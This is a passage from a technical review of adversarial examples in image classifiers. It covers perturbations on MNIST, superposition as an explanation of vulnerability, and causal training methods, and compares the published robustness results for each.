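MNIST is the only dataset in the table whose perturbations were recognisable without averaging. The test network identified the original digit from a single network's C&W perturbation 46% of the time, and averaging over 100 networks did not help. For photographs, single-network perturbations gave accuracy no better than chance. The MNIST result matches the pen strokes that Galloway and colleagues found in regularised digit classifiers, although the networks here had no special training against attack.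 C&W minimises the size of a successful change, so it should leave out anything that doesn't help, and the perturbation that remains evidently follows the digit.

Attacks often clip altered pixels to the range from 0 to 1, so a white pixel can only get darker and a black one only lighter. This matters particularly on simple backgrounds. On MNIST, clipping alone could make the digit visible in any perturbation, with bright strokes on a dark background after inversion. Menn and colleagues noticed this effect on a photograph of a lemon and left their perturbations unclipped.

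Recognising the original digit in a perturbation mainly shows where the perturbation is and whether it darkens or brightens the strokes. This is good evidence that attacks weaken features of the true class, but weaker evidence about whether they add features of the wrong one. Some averages did show another digit. For one image of a 1, the BIM average contained a blurred "4" and the C&W average a clear "7", but there is no count of how often this happened. The 101 networks also had the same design and differed only in their starting weights, so averaging had less variation to cancel than it did on ImageNet.

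### One pattern for each class

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, searched for a single pattern that would make a network assign almost any picture to a chosen class. They avoided free changes to the pixels, because these tend to find a network's weak spots. They took a real picture as a "canvas" and learned a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, that decides how much of the canvas x_c to paste onto another picture x_n:

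x̃ = m · x_c + (1 − m) · x_n

They chose the mask to minimise

−log f_y(x̃) + α · (1/n) · ‖m‖₁

where f_y is the network's probability for the chosen class y, n is the number of pixels, and α sets the penalty on large masks. They then kept only the pixels with the highest mask values, usually 5% of the picture.

For baseline networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the surviving pixels formed abstract shapes related to the class. Pasting these pixels onto pictures of other classes made the networks predict that class about 60% as often as real pictures of it did. The pasted pixels replace the originals outright, so these are not small perturbations. In a digit image, 5% of the pixels would be 39, enough for a visible piece of a stroke.

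When Zhao and colleagues learned the canvas along with the mask on ImageNet, the resulting patterns lost any recognisable shape and most of their pixels moved to the four corners. They think training has constrained the network least in the corners. This resembles MNIST, where the margins are always black, but the cause must be different because the corners of photographs vary.

They then applied the original method to networks trained on Ilyas and colleagues' robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10. The non-robust version gave mostly background noise, while an adversarially trained network gave clear, simplified shapes. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained on the non-robust version still classify most clean test pictures correctly, so these networks must have learned something about the classes, even though noise is what one would expect if non-robust features were just unstructured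 quirks. The method would miss a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, because the mask can only paste visible pixels from a canvas and the pattern would not survive being cut down to a small share of the pixels.

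## Small networks that store more features than they have dimensions

A perturbation with no recognizable shape might still consist of real features, if it changes many of them slightly and most are unrelated to the two classes involved. Such a perturbation could succeed if a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. This is called superposition.

The smallest case stores two features, a and b, in a single number, h = a − b. One later unit computes max(0, h) to recover a, and another computes max(0, −h) to recover b. This works as long as the two features rarely occur together. If each occurs independently in 1% of images, they interfere with each other only in the one image in 10,000 that contains both. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore say that features are in superposition only when their directions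 overlap and some decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

Interference occurs when one feature corrupts the reading of another. Natural inputs cause little interference because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced this idea and reported that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack when superposition formed. It left open how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

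### A task whose true class anyone can recompute

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic task without images. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, and each number is evidence for one class. The true class is the one whose evidence has the largest sum. Researchers can therefore find the true class of an altered input by adding up the evidence for each class, without the human judgment needed to decide whether an altered 3 is still a 3.

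Their network squeezes the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Input number i has a direction vᵢ in that layer, and the layer's state is

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + …

The score of class c is w_c·h, where w_c is the direction along which the network reads that class. Suppose an attacker wants to turn class j into class k. A perturbation δ changes the gap between the two scores by

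δ₁ · v₁·(w_k − w_j) + δ₂ · v₂·(w_k − w_j) + …

This is a dot product, so under an L2 budget it is largest when each δᵢ is proportional to the number it multiplies. After training, the direction that writes a class's evidence into the layer was nearly the same as the direction that reads it. With one input number per class, this gives

δᵢ ∝ vᵢ·(v_k − v_j)

If all the feature directions were at right angles, an attacker moving along the line from v_j to v_k would change only features j and k, removing evidence for the old class and adding evidence for the new one. When the directions overlap, the attacker also changes features of other classes, each in proportion to how far its direction lies along that line.

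### Five classes in two dimensions

In this example, five classes have one feature each, and the features' directions are unit vectors 72° apart in a plane. The input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) belongs to class 1. The table traces the smallest perturbation that moves this input to the boundary between classes 1 and 2.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vᵢ·(v₂ − v₁) | −0.69 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0 | −1.12 |
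| Perturbation | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Altered input | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Score before | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Score after | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.25 | −0.81 | −0.25 |

The true class is still clearly 1, since 0.86 is by far the largest number in the altered input, but the network gives classes 1 and 2 equal scores. The largest changes are to the features of classes 3 and 5, which are irrelevant to whether the input belongs to class 1 or 2. Changing them helps the attacker because v₃ is 72° from v₂ but 144° from v₁, so a little evidence for class 3 raises the score of class 2 and lowers that of class 1. The changes to these two features close 72% of the gap between the scores of classes 1 and 2.

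The perturbation has a length of 0.37. If the five directions were at right angles, the attacker would have to move from (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), a distance of 0.71. The true class also changes at that point, so beyond it 2 would be the correct output.

Stevinson and colleagues kept altered inputs within the valid range. Feature 5 is already at zero, so an attack cannot lower it by 0.22. The best remaining attack changes the input to (0.78, 0.22, 0.35, 0, 0), and this change has a length of 0.47. Similarly, an attacker cannot make a black pixel any darker.

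The advantage grows as more features share the same number of dimensions. If n unit vectors are spread evenly over m dimensions, the squared overlaps of any one vector with the whole set, including itself, add up to n/m. Reading along that vector is then √(n/m) times as sensitive to an L2 perturbation as it would be without overlap. For the five classes, this factor is √2.5, or about 1.6. The rest of the difference between 0.71 and 0.37 arises because the angle between classes 1 and 2 is less than 90°.

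Superposition therefore gives a third explanation of what perturbations exploit. Everything the attacker changes is a real feature that helps to classify some input, but feature 3 counts in favour of class 2 only because of how this network arranged its directions, not because of anything in the data. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the decision and fragile in a network that does not. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, by contrast, a feature's robustness depends only on the data and the perturbation budget.

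### Tests in the synthetic network

PGD found perturbations close to the predicted ones. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions gave a cosine similarity of zero.

This agreement is expected in any linear network. The gradient of the gap between two scores is the same everywhere, and the formula is that gradient, so an L2 attack would follow it whether or not the directions overlapped. Shi and colleagues likewise note that the attack formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. PGD probably falls short of a perfect match because it has to stay in the valid range and because cross-entropy also involves the other classes. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, still reached a cosine of 0.55 in the largest network,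 so the direction isn't just an artefact of PGD.

Changing the amount of superposition gives better evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any budget they tried. They also kept the layer at two dimensions and varied the number of classes. In their October 2025 preprint, accuracy under attack at ε = 0.1 was 100% with two classes, 88% with four, 75% with six and 56% with eight, while clean accuracy stayed above 99%. In another test, they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then had no effect on that class's inputs.

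The networks also make mistakes without an attacker when enough of the input numbers are nonzero. One network with five classes, 15 input numbers and two dimensions was right 99% of the time when about 2% of the numbers were nonzero, and 53% of the time when all of them were. So an attack on such a network works partly by turning a sparse input into a dense one, a kind the training data almost never contained. This resembles a step in an off-data direction, although every number the attacker changes does vary in the training set.

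### Transfer through shared geometry

Rotating all the directions in a network together preserves every angle between them and every vᵢ·(v_k − v_j). Two networks with completely different weights can therefore have the same best attacks if they arrange the features at the same angles.

The perturbation from the table has no effect on a second network that also spaces five classes 72° apart, but in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3 around the circle. The changes to features 3 and 5 exactly cancel the effect of the changes to features 1 and 2, so the second network's hidden layer does not change. Like the perturbations Nakkiran constructed on photographs, this one fools one network but not another, even though it consists entirely of features that both networks use.

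What decides the arrangement, according to Stevinson and colleagues, is which inputs tend to be active together, because training moves those apart to limit interference. They compared three kinds of training data, with 45 pairs of networks for each:

- With independent inputs, any arrangement that separates the classes will do. Attacks transferred 5% of the time.
- With inputs correlated in pairs, training fixes the angle within each pair and little else. Transfer was 33%.
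- With inputs correlated around a ring, so that neighbouring classes are often active together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement. Transfer was 98%.

Some of the increase may have occurred because correlated data also made the networks less robust, and a less robust network is easier to fool with any perturbation. With six classes at ε = 0.1, accuracy under attack was 46% in the preprint's fully correlated condition and 75% in the uncorrelated one. I don't think this can account for a rise to 98%, but comparing pairs of networks with equal robustness and different geometry would settle the question.

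### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs from CIFAR-10 and inserted a narrow layer just before the classification head, the final step that turns the network's internal state into ten scores. The ten classes have to overlap heavily when this layer has two dimensions, but have room to spread out when it has ten. When an attack made a network classify a truck as a car, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

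They tested whether overlap predicts such side effects by computing two lists for each successful attack. The first records how strongly the perturbation pushes towards each class in pixel space, and the second records how far each class's direction lies along the line from the true class to the target. They left the true class and the target out of both lists and correlated the remaining values. The table shows the results at ε = 2/255.

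| Dimensions | Average overlap of classes | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations have the same problem as the "sphere" probe on the attacked lemon. Both lists use the same class directions, so they agree whenever the attack moves the narrow layer roughly from the true class towards the target, and a successful attack has to do something like that. The correlations also depend on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a random movement that happens to favour the target has an average cosine of 0.64 with the line between the classes, compared with 0.26 in ten dimensions. Part of the fall from 0.89 to 0.16 therefore comes from geometry and would appear with any attack.

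The last column is the hardest to reconcile with the superposition account. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs rose with clean accuracy, from 50% to 77%, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. They conclude that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. But the overlap between classes also fell to a fifth without making the network harder to fool. The attack succeeded on 80% of the images the network had classified correctly with two dimensions and on 85% with ten, whereas removing the overlap in the synthetic task removed every successful attack. Overlap in the classification head evidently shapes what an attack does to the other classes, but these transformers have some other weakness that is enough by itself to make them vulnerable. It might be superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't measure.

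Ten-class classifiers also rarely have an engineered bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues respond that ImageNet classifiers do have a bottleneck, since a ResNet-18 reads 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, and that strong weight decay can create one. Without any narrow layer, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that regularisation may therefore create vulnerability. However, the correlation describes the structure of attacks, not how easily they succeed. In Tanay and Griffin's digit classifiers, stronger regularisation moved the decision boundary further from the images.

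### Modular addition

The October 2025 preprint, unlike the final version, describes a network that is easy to attack even though Stevinson and colleagues say it has no superposition. The network adds two whole numbers and outputs the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. Each input number is a list of p entries, with a 1 in the position for that number and zeros elsewhere. The network learned to represent the numbers as sines and cosines at a few frequencies and to add them using trigonometry.

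An attacker can distort the sines and cosines by mixing small amounts of other numbers into the input. For the sum 0 + 0, PGD succeeded with a perturbation of L2 length 0.17. A perturbation that Stevinson and colleagues built by hand from cosines needed a length of 0.22, and changing a single entry needed 0.97. After training with a mathematical guarantee of robustness, attackers needed larger perturbations, but the successful attacks still disturbed the same frequencies.

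Whether this network lacks superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are the sines and cosines, each can have its own dimension. If they are the p input numbers, many numbers share a few dimensions, as the five classes on a circle do on a smaller scale. Either way, the attack exploits overlap between the directions that represent inputs the task treats as separate. The final version of the paper claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

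### Superposition as the main cause

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples and could explain every major observation about them. In their view, perturbations look like noise because an attack changes many features that all interfere with its target but are otherwise unrelated.

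The small networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. Each output passes through a ReLU with a negative bias, which removes weak interference. Suppose a feature's overlap with each of the other 99 has magnitude 0.2, and its bias is −0.2. One other feature at full strength contributes at most 0.2, which the bias cancels. But if an attacker changes all 99 by 0.02, each in the direction that raises the output, they contribute 99 × 0.02 × 0.2 ≈ 0.40 and the output rises to about 0.20. This perturbation has a length of about 0.2. The bias would cancel a change of the same length made only to the feature itself.

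Gorton and Lewis varied how sparse the features were, which controls how many the network stores per dimension. Vulnerability here means how much an attack worsens the network's reconstruction of its input, since these networks don't classify. With attacks constructed as in *Toy Models of Superposition*, vulnerability had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of features per dimension. With ordinary gradient attacks it also rose, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs, like a and b in h = a − b. In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in the pair of networks they compared, the robust one had half the average interference.

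For real images, they used ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, some with adversarial training. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and used the reconstruction error as a stand-in for superposition. More robust networks had lower error at a given sparsity. In the last stage, PGD attacks activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean photographs did, while FGSM attacks activated about as many as clean photographs.

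Gorton and Lewis could not think of another reason for the lower error, but simpler activations could also explain it. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint detail, which may make its activations simpler and so easier to reconstruct, whether or not its features overlap less. Shi and colleagues also consider the link to superposition untested.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition would also explain the relabelling experiment, because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. The five-class example partly supports this. By the formula, the perturbation towards class 2, averaged over the other four starting classes, raises feature 2 by 0.25 and features 1 and 3 by 0.08, and lowers features 4 and 5 by 0.20. Because feature 2 rises the most, a new network could learn the right feature from these perturbations. It would have more trouble with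 shifted targets, because every perturbation towards class 2 would start from class 1 and raise feature 3 the most.

### Robust digit networks with more features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the only experiments on superposition here with simple backgrounds, and on CIFAR-10. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and computed pᵢ, the share of the total activation that belongs to autoencoder feature i. The effective number of features is

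F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

F is 50 if 50 features share the activation equally, and close to 1 if one of them has nearly all of it. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives their measure of superposition.

When the task was to separate only two classes, adversarial training increased the number of features, up to double. With all ten classes, it often reduced the number, by as much as 60%. Single-layer MNIST networks with 8 units lost features at every level of difficulty, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. On FashionMNIST, the effect shifted towards losses. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks add defensive features if they have spare capacity and otherwise have to drop features.

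They take this to contradict the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. It does contradict the prediction that robust networks always hold fewer features, but F measures how evenly activation is spread over the autoencoder's features, not the angles between them. Suppose a layer of 512 units goes from 50 effective features to 100. By their measure, it goes from about 0.1 to 0.2 features per unit, and all 100 could still be at right angles. An increase in features is a problem for an account based on interference only if the features can no longer all be at right angles.

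### Neurons with a single job

Researchers proposed superposition partly to explain why some neurons respond to several features. Another possible objection is that if most neurons turned out to respond mainly to one feature, superposition might seem rare too.

However, mixed neurons and superposition can each occur without the other. Shi and colleagues explain that rotating a set of orthogonal features away from the neurons' axes makes every neuron respond to several features without making the features interfere. Each block of Stevinson and colleagues' transformer has 1,536 neurons that write their results into a shared state of 384 dimensions. Even if each neuron responded to a single, different feature, their output directions would have to overlap, because there are four neurons for each dimension.

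The objection applies more strongly to the measurements. Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that a layer contains many more features than neurons. If the neurons are already close to the right units, an autoencoder may be splitting them into pieces. Its feature counts and reconstruction errors would then be weaker evidence about superposition in image classifiers as well.

### What superposition predicts for digits

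An ordinary digit classifier has ten classes and often hundreds of hidden units, so its class directions don't have to overlap. If superposition makes it vulnerable, the overlap must be between smaller features, such as loops, corners and the ends of strokes. A plain background also leaves the network with fewer features to store, because there is no sky or grass. If superposition is the cause, digit classifiers should therefore be harder to fool than photograph classifiers. They are, when compared by the perturbation sizes normally used for each, but the strong contrast between ink and background would produce the same difference.

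Superposition can't fully explain adversarial vulnerability, even on digits. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression model has no hidden layer that could store more features than it has dimensions, yet it misclassified nearly every digit perturbed with FGSM.

Superposition makes more distinctive predictions about where a perturbation falls. If an attack from 3 to 8 only exchanged features of the two classes, it would change the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Under superposition, it should also add and remove faint pieces of other digits, such as the open top of a 4, wherever those pieces interfere with the decision. Many overlapping faint pieces would look like noise to a person. The blurred "4" and clear "7" that Menn and colleagues found in averaged perturbations of a 1 might be such pieces, though they could equally be features of the attack's target class.

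The always-black margin is an exception because a perturbation there is evidence of leftover weights rather than superposition, even though the interference formula also assigns a change to those pixels.

How well attacks transfer between networks should depend on the errors those networks share. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on millions of photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached nearly 100%, and the order of the classes in the narrow layer varied randomly between runs. They think the classes had the same order in earlier networks because those networks had difficulty separating the same classes. Digit classifiers make few errors, so digit networks with a similar bottleneck should differ from one another in how they arrange the classes, and should share fewer attacks.

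Changing the width of the hidden layer could help distinguish the effects of superposition from those of leftover weights. In a wider layer, the same features can lie closer to right angles, so they should interfere less and the network should be harder to fool. If leftover weights are the cause, widening the layer should not help, because in Melamed and colleagues' bound the off-data gradient depends on the fraction of active units, not their number. One could train networks of increasing width on the same digits, attack them only through pixels that vary in the training set, and see whether wider networks take larger perturbations to fool.

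## Causal networks compared with baseline networks under attack

Leftover weights and superposition are side effects of how a particular network stores what it has learned. Causal training is based on a different explanation, that attacks exploit spurious features, which occur with the label but don't determine it. If this is right, a network that ignores these features should resist attacks even if it never trained on perturbed images.

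*Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) illustrates the claim with a digit classifier that recognises a 1 by counting vertical edges. Pictures of 1s contain many vertical edges, so the count predicts the label even if the network never learns the digit's overall structure. An attacker then only has to add edges to fool the classifier, which is much easier than redrawing the digit.

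How much easier the attack is depends on how the network measures edges. If it adds up the differences in brightness between horizontal neighbours, a white stroke 20 pixels tall on a black background scores 2 × 20 × 1 = 40, because it has two sides. An attacker who brightens every other column of an empty 28×28 image by 0.1 creates 27 × 28 = 756 differences of 0.1, which score about 76, more than the real stroke. If the network counts only differences above 0.5, the same stripes on black score zero. Edge counting is just as spurious in this second network, but this perturbation can't exploit it. It is also debatable whether vertical edges are spurious, since a 1 consists largely of them.

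Tang and colleagues' general argument is harder to test than their example. They assume that a valid perturbation leaves the causal part of the prediction unchanged, because the object in the picture stays the same. It then follows by definition that any change in the network's output comes from the spurious part, even if the perturbation exploits only leftover random weights.

A real test requires specifying the spurious feature before the attack. Tang and colleagues did this with a synthetic dataset in which a geometric shape determines the class and coloured blocks merely accompany it. PGD mostly altered the coloured blocks when attacking an ordinarily trained network, but succeeded against a network trained with their causal method only by altering the shapes. Attacks evidently use a strong spurious feature when the data contain one. MNIST has no coloured blocks, so we can't infer from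 this result whether its digits contain a comparable feature.

### The adjustment formula

Most causal networks try to approximate a calculation called back-door adjustment, from Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference. If s stands for the spurious feature, the adjusted probability of a label is

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ_s P(Y|X, s) · P(s)

The expression do(X) means setting X deliberately, which breaks its usual association with s. An ordinary classifier estimates P(Y|X), which is the same sum with P(s|X) in place of P(s). It weights each value of s by its probability given the image, whereas the adjusted version uses its overall probability.

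Suppose the spurious feature is stroke width, which is either thin or thick, and a blurred image has a 0.9 probability of being a 7 if its strokes are thin and 0.5 if they are thick. If the two widths are equally common, the adjusted probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If thin strokes are 90% likely given the image, the ordinary estimate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. The extra 0.16 comes from the association between the image and the stroke width.

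The blur matters in this example because a sharp image clearly shows its stroke width, which fixes s. The term for the other width then depends on how this same image should be labelled if its strokes had a width they don't have, and no training image can show that. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out a related gap in photographs, where some classes never occur in some settings, such as fish in the sky, so there are no data for estimating those terms.

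Networks therefore have to approximate the sum. They can add random noise to an internal signal that represents s, take values of s from other images, or sort the training images into groups with similar s. All three methods require isolating s first.

Tang and colleagues think this is unrealistic for features too faint to observe, so they use an instrumental variable, which changes the image but has no connection with the spurious feature. In a linear example, let the output be y = wx + c, where c is the unknown spurious contribution. If x = 1 gives y = 5 and x = 4 gives y = 11, then w = (11 − 5)/(4 − 1) = 2, whatever c is. Their method, CiiV, varies the image with masks that imitate the uneven sampling of the human retina. The spurious contribution cancels only if it stays the same under every mask, which is doubtful for images because a mask that hides part of a digit also hides the edges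 there.

### Four ways to separate the signals

*Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness* (Ness, Marijan and Bose, 2023) compared four networks that split their input, in quite different ways, into a causal signal c and a spurious signal s.

*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) presents CAMA, a generative classifier that treats an image as the joint effect of a digit, a writing style and a manipulation, such as a shift to one side. During training, the manipulation variable is set to zero for clean images. To classify a new image, CAMA samples writing styles for each of the ten digits and scores how well each combination accounts for the pixels. This method is close to that of ABS, Schott and colleagues' reconstruction-based classifier, which has a style code but no manipulation variable.

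CaaM, from Wang and colleagues, computes an attention map z over a layer's features x and splits them with two complementary masks:

c = sigmoid(z) · x and s = sigmoid(−z) · x

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the two masks always add up to 1. Training alternates between two steps. One sorts the training images into groups in which the relation between s and the label differs as much as possible, and the other trains c to predict the label equally well in every group. Wang and colleagues built CaaM for photographs of familiar objects on unfamiliar backgrounds, such as a bear on the kind of ground where most training pictures show birds. They did not design it to resist attacks.

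*CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) passes the image through an ordinary network and multiplies the resulting features by two matrices to produce two outputs, c and s, that are at right angles to each other. Separate classifiers learn to predict the label from c and from a noisy version of s, using both clean images and images perturbed by PGD.

As Ness and colleagues describe it, DICE computes the loss gradient of a reference classifier, sets the pixels with the largest gradients to zero, and treats what remains as a sample of s. It then adds a weighted sum of stored samples (20 in this study) to each image, and it also trains on images perturbed by PGD. In MNIST, background pixels are already zero, so the "spurious" sample is the same digit with some of its pixels missing.

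### Scores on MNIST

Ness and colleagues trained all four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset to CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. CaaM, CausalAdv and DICE used the ResNet18 architecture, while CAMA used its own. The seven attacks were four versions of PGD, two of C&W and one of FGSM, each limited to perturbations of either 8/255 per pixel or an L2 norm of 1.0.

They measured separation with a distance correlation. For every pair of images, they computed how far apart the two c signals are and how far apart the two s signals are, then checked whether these distances rise and fall together. Separation is 1 minus this correlation, so 1 means c and s are independent. They measured pixel information by training a decoder to reconstruct the image from s. A value of 0 means s did not help the reconstruction, and 0.5 means it roughly halved the error. The table gives the MNIST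 results, with accuracy under attack averaged over the seven attacks.

| Network | Trained on attacks | Clean | Under attack | Separation | Pixel information in s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | No | 95.6% | 81.8% | 0.916 | 0.115 |
| CaaM | No | 99.6% | 18.3% | 0.016 | 0.529 |
| CausalAdv | Yes | 99.3% | 97.4% | 0.715 | 0.002 |
| DICE | Yes | 99.1% | 97.0% | 0.743 | 0.060 |

The study has no baseline network, which makes these scores hard to interpret, but other experiments give a rough idea of how one would perform. Half of the digits that Schott and colleagues tested on a plain convolutional network needed an L2 change of at least 1.1 or a per-pixel change of at least 0.08 to be misclassified. Both figures are above the budgets here (8/255 is 0.031), so a plain network should still classify at least half of its digits correctly under each attack. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts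 Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports that an undefended fully connected network still classified 56% correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255.

CaaM's 18.3% is far below both baselines. Neither baseline was a ResNet18, so the gap may not be due to causal training, but nothing suggests that the training helped. However, the network hardly separated c from s on MNIST. If z is near zero everywhere, both masks are about one half, and c and s are two copies of the same signal. That could happen if training found no spurious feature that differed between groups of digits. In that case, the score is evidence that CaaM doesn't work on digits, but weak evidence about networks that do ignore spurious features.

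The 97% scores are less impressive than they look because the attacks could change each pixel by at most about 0.03, compared with the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues' network withstood in 2017.

Hua and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training the same three-layer network in several ways and attacking it with a budget of 50/255, or about 0.2 per pixel. One training method adds a variational information bottleneck, which makes the last layer's features random and penalises the information they carry about the image. Their own method, CausalIB, adds a causal term to the bottleneck. This term treats the noise in the features as an instrumental variable and penalises the network when its output does not change in proportion to that noise. They also tested CiiV.

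| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.1% | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Bottleneck only | 98.7% | 66.1% | 41.8% | 4.0% |
| CiiV | 97.9% | 71.8% | 48.5% | 15.0% |
| CausalIB | 98.9% | 81.1% | 53.7% | 14.1% |
| Adversarial training | 93.9% | 78.3% | 69.8% | 41.9% |

Both causal methods did much better than the baseline, but the bottleneck alone accounts for most of CausalIB's gain on digits. The causal term added about 12 points under PGD, and when Hua and colleagues gave it 20 times as much weight, accuracy under PGD fell to 20.5%. Requiring a proportional response to noise also regularises a network, which could help whether or not the digits contain spurious features. On pictures of clothing, which also have a plain background, both causal methods did far worse than adversarial training.

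### The correlation between separation and robustness

Ness and colleagues tested four networks on three datasets and measured robustness by the share of its clean accuracy that each network lost under attack. Their main result is that, across these 12 cases, networks that better separated c from s tended to be more robust (r = 0.82). Networks with more pixel information in s tended to be less robust (r = −0.60). Ness and colleagues consider the first result strong evidence that causal separation helps, but they add that four designs and three fairly simple datasets cannot settle the question.

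Adversarial training is the most obvious confound. CausalAdv and DICE both trained on PGD images with the same per-pixel budget as the test attacks, and CaaM did not. This difference matters a lot on CIFAR-100, where CaaM separated its signals better than DICE did (0.315 against 0.196), but its accuracy under attack was only 1.7%, compared with 22.3% for DICE. Comparing the two adversarially trained networks removes most of the confound. CausalAdv's separation on CIFAR-100 was 0.896, more than four times DICE's, but its accuracy under attack was only 1.4 points higher. On CIFAR-10, the two networks differed by 0.51 in separation and 5.7 points in accuracy under attack.

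The correlation also depends heavily on CaaM, which had low separation and very large losses on all three datasets. Without its three points, r falls to about 0.48, which would arise by chance roughly one time in five with the remaining nine points.

Measuring robustness by the accuracy lost under attack, rather than the accuracy that remains, favours weak classifiers. CAMA classified 15.2% of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly when they were clean and 9.2% under attack. Because it lost only 6 points, it ranks as the most robust network on that dataset by this measure, although CausalAdv classified more than twice as many pictures correctly under attack. The correlation between separation and accuracy under attack was 0.43, which was not statistically significant.

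A network can have high separation without having sorted causal features from spurious ones. For CAMA, Ness and colleagues took c from the part of the network that represents the digit's label, which the design keeps apart from the style code from the start. For CausalAdv, s contained almost no recoverable information about the image. An empty signal is independent of everything, so replacing s with pure noise would give a perfect score. Ness and colleagues discuss this problem, which other researchers had raised about separating style from content, but leave open what a good spurious signal should contain. They also noticed that late in DICE's training on CIFAR-100, separation rose while accuracy under PGD fell.

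A better test of the causal part is to add it to adversarial training and change nothing else. Zhang, Gong and colleagues could do this because CausalAdv reduces to Mądry and colleagues' method when the terms for s and for clean images have zero weight. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 95.75% without the spurious-signal term and 96.37% with it, a gain of 0.62 points, or about 62 of the 10,000 test digits. The gain over TRADES, another form of adversarial training, was 0.17 points. These are the best scores during training. At the end of training, the gains were 0.34 points over Mądry and colleagues' method and 1.74 points over TRADES, so part of the benefit may be that the network deteriorates less when it trains for too long.

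On CIFAR-10 the same change raised accuracy under PGD from 51.9% to 54.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.6% to 80.4%. The larger gain fits the causal claim, because photographs contain more features that can vary independently of the object. But the extra term also trains a second classifier on features that the main one ignores, for both clean and perturbed images. This could make the whole layer more stable under attack even in data without spurious features. Replacing s with an arbitrary projection of the same size would show how much of the gain depends on the causal reasoning.

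### Random and generative parts

CAMA is the only network in the comparison that did well on digits without adversarial training, but its 81.8% is also the least certain score in the table. CAMA samples the manipulation and the writing style at random each time it classifies an image, so its gradient changes with every sample. An attack that follows these noisy gradients takes steps that partly cancel. All seven attacks in the study follow gradients, so 81.8% is best read as an upper limit. An attacker could average the gradient over many samples at each step, or use a method that needs only the predicted labels, such as the Boundary Attack.

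Even if the score is accurate, the generative design may explain it better than the causal variables do. ABS still classified 80% of digits correctly at an L2 length of 1.5, which is 50% larger than the budget here, although it has no variable for manipulations. Zhang, Zhang and Li also tested two networks that have hidden random variables but predict the label directly instead of generating the image. Both did much worse than CAMA under PGD.

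Zhang, Zhang and Li's original experiments concentrated on shifted digits. A fully connected baseline trained on clean MNIST failed when they shifted the digits horizontally or vertically, and training it on one kind of shift made it worse at the other. CAMA did somewhat better. It improved a great deal after fine-tuning on unlabelled test images, which adjusts only the parts of the network that represent manipulations. As little as 1% of the shifted images was enough for this improvement. Shifts suit the method because they change the image without changing the digit, and they don't depend on which digit it is.

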